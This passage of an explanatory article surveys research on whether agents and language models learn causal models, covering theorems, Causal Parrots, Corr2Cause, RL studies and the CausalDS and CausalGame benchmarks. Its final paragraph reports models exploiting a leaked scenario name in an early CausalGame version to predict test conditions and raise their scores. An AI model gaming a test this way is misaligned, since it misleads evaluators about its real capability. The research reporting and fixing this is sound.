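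Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. They used the method to recover causal models from agents' choices in randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

### Later versions of the theorem

The first assumption excludes most agents that act in the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, so their theorem also covers a robot that moves and changes objects. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm for this case. The algorithm requires the agent to choose perfectly, not just with low regret, and it needs some prior knowledge of the graph, including which variables directly determine the reward. It does not recover the probabilities for variables that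 the agent's decision directly affects.

Other theorems vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can achieve many goals requiring several steps must have learned to predict how its actions change the state of the world, though it need not know how things that happen at the same moment affect each other. An agent that only plans one step ahead need not have learned to predict the effects of its actions at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends it to agents that do well on average instead of in every case.

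### Why training may not produce such an agent

The theorem of Richens and Everitt establishes what a robust agent must have learned, but not that any training method will make an agent robust. They point out that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn the model if the training data don't determine it.

The records of exercise and mood, for example, fit both a model in which exercise affects mood and one in which mood affects exercise. The two models predict different effects on mood when someone sets the amount of exercise, and no method that learns from these records alone can guarantee low regret under both. The theorem implies that the limits on learning causes from passive data also limit robustness.

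The theorem also requires much more robustness than most practical tests do. In Nastl and Hardt's comparison, models with no special knowledge of causes did best when the setting changed from one American state or group of patients to another. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody tested those models under every possible intervention.

The agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that someone who sees all of its choices can work out the model from them. The agent need not store the model as separate parts for the sun, the clouds and the ice cream. A long table listing the best action after each possible intervention would also satisfy the theorem.

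## Can language models learn about causes from text?

Records of people's exercise and mood can't show which affects the other. A library can, because it also contains reports of experiments, such as "when researchers assigned people at random to an exercise programme, their mood improved". A language model learns from both kinds of text by predicting the next word. It never intervenes during this training, but it learns from text by many people who did.

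### Learning science by reading

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher who read Kirk and Krueger's essay, argued that a model would pick up causal principles and facts from human text. He added that he had learned science from books and papers rather than by running controlled experiments. He thought such a model might even make reasonable guesses about what would happen when a model like itself started to interact with the world, and that reinforcement learning on real interactions would then improve those guesses.

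Krueger expected models to imitate human talk about causes, but was more doubtful that they would reason causally internally. Evans pointed out that GPT-3, an early language model, could already solve maths problems that combine facts about the world with abstract reasoning, without being fine-tuned on them. He also argued that people do their more sophisticated causal reasoning explicitly rather than by intuition. Krueger replied that doing well on a certain range of maths problems is different from doing maths robustly. He was more optimistic about models that use external tools, but thought tools might not remove concerns about how the system reasons internally.

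Tests on unfamiliar problems can show how robust a model's answers are, but they reveal less about its internal reasoning.

### What the next-word loss can distinguish

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) claims that pretraining provides no information about interventions, which would undermine Evans's argument. The paper argues that the next-word loss is the same for reasoning about associations and reasoning about interventions when both produce the same output. Its proof compares a world in which X affects Y with one in which a hidden variable affects both. The two worlds can have the same P(Y ∣ X), and the proof assumes that the loss depends only on this probability. Training would then change the weights in the same way in both worlds.

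This is correct if the text contains only passive records of X and Y. But suppose the text also describes what happened when an ice cream seller chose people's clothes. The table shows how often people in the sunny town buy ice cream if the weather is the common cause, and how often they buy it if wearing shorts itself makes them do so.

| What the text describes | Weather is the common cause | Shorts cause ice cream |
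|---|---|---|
| A person chose shorts | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| A person chose trousers | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| The seller put a person in shorts | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| The seller put a person in trousers | 64.0% | 44.5% |

Only the last two rows differ between the two worlds. If the weather is the common cause, a model that predicts a purchase with 64% probability after "the seller put her in shorts" has an average loss of 0.653 on the next words, compared with 0.696 for a model that predicts 77%. Gradient descent therefore favours the first model, which learns P(ice cream ∣ do(shorts)) as an ordinary association between words, because the description of the intervention is part of the input.

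Chang and Geng's conclusion therefore does not hold for text that describes interventions and their results. It does hold for a pair of variables that nobody has experimented on or explained, where a model has to rely on general knowledge, such as which kinds of things usually affect which others. The loss also rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, so a model can learn a false causal claim as easily as a true one if enough people repeat it.

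They make the same claim about reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A model that reaches a correct answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons well. But the two kinds of reasoning give different answers to many questions. In the example, bad reasoning gives 77% and good reasoning gives 64%, so a reward based on the true effect of the intervention would favour good reasoning.

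Chang and Geng tested six models on 1,360 scenarios designed so that the answer suggested by association is wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a wrong answer in 17.3% of them, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 0.9%. Developers have released stronger models since. Chang and Geng see the errors as a sign of a structural problem, but the error rates are surprisingly low if training provides no information about interventions. A general tendency to reject causal claims may explain part of the result, since rejecting such a claim is the right answer in both of the cases that the paper describes at length.

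Some of the errors came from failing to apply available knowledge. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its mistakes when the researchers only asked whether it was sure, and 77.6% when they told it that it was wrong and explained the causal flaw. In a larger test, it did about as well with equally long feedback that contained no causal vocabulary, so it could often find the flaw itself.

### Causal parrots

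Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text can contain the answers to causal questions, but argue that language models merely recite them. One of their examples starts from a real correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per person, which probably exists because wealth promotes both. In a simplified version, three coin tosses decide whether a country is wealthy, whether it likes chocolate and whether it values research. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and likes chocolate, and it has many laureates if it is wealthy and values research.

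Suppose half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many Nobel laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries, only because wealth increases both. If every country were made to eat more chocolate, the share with many laureates would still be a quarter. Figures for chocolate and laureates alone can't show this, but a text that describes the graph Chocolate ← Wealth → Laureates can.

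Zečević and colleagues call the source of such a text a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about another such model. They define a model M₂ as meta to M₁ if passive observations of M₂ can be used to answer questions about interventions in M₁. They describe this as a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data themselves contain the necessary causal assumptions.

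They then propose a conjecture, the "correlation of causal facts", that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and the answer minimises the training error. They write that, apart from getting some questions right, such a model "is not causal and cannot be". Working out from measurements that temperature falls with altitude can count as understanding, they argue, but reading it on Wikipedia lacks that component. The conjecture would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since text contains false claims too.

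Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM behind a model's training text and showing that the causal facts are the answers with the lowest loss. Zečević and colleagues consider this close to impossible, so they tested only whether models give the right answers. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 may have seen some of these questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already online. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", while GPT-3 answered none correctly. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

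GPT-4 probably applied a general rule about chains of causes, because it had no facts about quabs to recite. Zečević and colleagues could reply that this rule was also in the training text. But if the conjecture covers general rules as well as particular facts, it is much closer to Evans's view that models learn principles from text and apply them to new cases. The two views then differ mainly on whether this counts as causal reasoning.

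### Learning to experiment from recordings

Text about science describes methods as well as results. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating recordings of an expert.

Each recording involved five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its results to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the expert's actions, and the transformer took no actions itself during training.

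The researchers left one kind of causal link out of the recordings. D never affected E in training, either directly or through other variables, though the two could correlate because of a common cause. In the tests, the strongest influence on E came through D. An agent that had only learned which variables usually affect E would have ignored D.

When the agents were allowed to act, they earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler strategies can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agents' choices with four of them. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable, one chose the variable that had changed it most, and two relied on correlations. The agents' choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of these. Further tests showed that the agents needed to run the experiments themselves,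 not just observe the variables.

A harder version had ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered. The agents learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations of variables that had not appeared in the recordings.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because, as Lampinen and colleagues put it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". The recordings showed interventions and their results, and the agents could gather more such data in the tests. They had learned a procedure for finding causes that also worked for a link they had never encountered. Unlike the expert who knew which box held the prize, this expert chose its actions using only experimental results that the agent could also see.

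Explanations can help when the data alone leave several possibilities open. In another task, the object that earned a reward always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. The rewards therefore didn't show which feature mattered, as with the pictures in which the digit and the photograph always agreed. Some agents also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned only the shape, while others learned to predict explanations about texture. When the features later pointed to different objects, these agents chose by the feature their explanations had described.

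Lampinen and colleagues gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model trained only to predict text. One of three features determined the reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which. Its prompt contained four solved examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could then identify the third feature when that one determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two features. Developers have since released much stronger models.

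The causal graphs in these experiments were small and had no loops, and the researchers designed the agents' inputs and outputs to match the variables. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents that also train by acting to learn more robust strategies.

### Inferring causes without familiar names

When a model answers a question about smoking and cancer, we can't tell whether it inferred the answer or remembered it. Jin, Liu and colleagues therefore created Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables named only by letters, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023).

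For example, suppose there are three variables and no hidden ones. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The claim that A directly causes C is then valid, because A → C ← B is the only graph that fits. Now suppose that A and B also correlate, but become independent once we know C. Three Markov equivalent graphs fit, and A causes C in only one of them. The claim is therefore invalid, because a valid claim must hold in every graph that fits the correlations.

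A model could be right 84.8% of the time by always answering "no", so Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it answers "yes" to. Random guessing scores 20.4 out of 100. The best of 17 models scored 33.4, and GPT-4 scored 29.1.

RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, scored 94.7 after fine-tuning on the questions, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the right answers, so the model must have relied partly on shortcuts in the wording.

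Later models did much better, especially with instructions on how to proceed. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) divided the task into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs. The algorithm first connects every pair of variables, then removes the links that the independences rule out, and finally works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. Asking about one step at a time improved the results of five models, even when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

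In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave the same algorithm to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | F1, all steps in one prompt | F1, four separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

GPT-4's score of 29.1 came from a prompt without the algorithm, so the difference is not entirely due to better models. The prompts also specified which method to use, so the test mainly shows that the models can carry it out. But the variables had no meanings, so the models couldn't have relied on memory of what causes what. Both models are now far behind the strongest ones.

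### Rewarding correct causal answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Two studies compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models on probability questions about causal graphs, at all three of Pearl's levels. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on new questions, including ones from other levels, but only for some combinations of model size and training level. The training helped only if the models were already fairly competent, in which case they made fewer mistakes in intermediate calculations and got better at summing over the possible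 values of other variables.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained language models on counterfactual questions written as computer code and found improvements at every model size it tested. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' answers for new causal structures and for problems in ordinary language, but supervised fine-tuning did not. These models are much weaker than current ones.

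In both studies, the correct answers came from a known causal model, so the rewards contained information about interventions or counterfactuals, which Chang and Geng's claim leaves out.

### New stories with new data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested more recent models on problems closer to a data analyst's work. For each problem, a program generates a new causal model and data from it, and a language model writes a story that describes the causes. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The model being tested has to decide which variables to leave out when it estimates the effect of irrigation, or whether the effect can be determined.

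The models could write and run code. For some questions, the causal graph and data could not determine the answer, and the correct response was to say so. The table shows the results for six of the models on 100 tasks, averaged over three runs. The first column covers the roughly one third of tasks that the researchers marked simply as right or wrong. The second shows the typical error of numerical answers, relative to the scale of the quantity.

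| Model | Correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.103 |

Refusals by the provider's safety system affected Claude Fable 5.1's result. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. The first column covers only about 34 tasks, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-6 Astra answered 32 of the tasks correctly in all three runs.

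These models are unlikely to have remembered the answers, because the stories and data were new. Some stories included familiar causal pairs, but the results were stable when Leban and colleagues replaced the story and the variable names. GPT-6 Astra can therefore apply causal methods to unfamiliar cases, including deciding when the evidence is insufficient. But the stories already described which variables affected which others, so the models did not have to discover those relationships.

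### Finding a hidden mechanism

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves this discovery to the model. The model designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits a final design and a short report explaining it. The score is the share of 1,000 drones with this design that survive.

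In one family of scenarios, bad weather damages antennas, but working antennas send out signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have damaged antennas. The best design protects antennas very little, although the damage might suggest that they need more protection. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference destroys drones and also correlates with their altitude, so altitude appears to matter more than it does.

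Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, which came out later. Claude Opus 4.5's drone designs had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%. Random designs averaged 52.0%, and the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. When the models no longer received data biased towards surviving drones, their average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

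More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 58.7% without extended reasoning and 59.1% with it. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction. A better program for running the agents raised survival by an average of 6.9 points across the five models tested, but did not improve their understanding of the causes.

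Three language models graded the reports and gave only 5% to 7% of sessions credit for causal reasoning. Even successful designs often came with poor explanations. In the scenarios with hidden interference, only two sessions came close to the best possible survival rate, and neither received credit for causal reasoning.

Both measures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The best possible designs come from the equations behind the game, which the models could not see. If a model divides its 200 drones evenly among ten designs, it tests each design with 20 drones. For a design with a true survival rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect reasoner could easily pick the wrong design. The grading also rewarded reports that described intermediate steps and proposed further tests, which a short report might leave out.

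However, some of the models' choices were clearly poor. In about 10% of the sessions with the antenna problem, a model tried a design with a suitably weak antenna but then submitted one with a much stronger one. In one of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 had seen 70% of the drones with the weak antenna survive.

Correct explanations were also associated with better final results. Chen and colleagues compared sessions in which 75% to 85% of the drones survived in testing. When the report explained the causes correctly, survival was on average 3.0 percentage points higher in the final evaluation than in testing. When it did not, survival was 4.5 points lower, as we would expect if a design had done well in testing partly through luck in a small sample.

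Some models found a shortcut in an early version of the test. The software revealed the scenario's name, and 13 models repeated it in some of their reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro inferred from a name containing "env_shift" that conditions would change before the final evaluation. In the sessions where models had picked up the name, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed it. They made this fix before collecting their main results.
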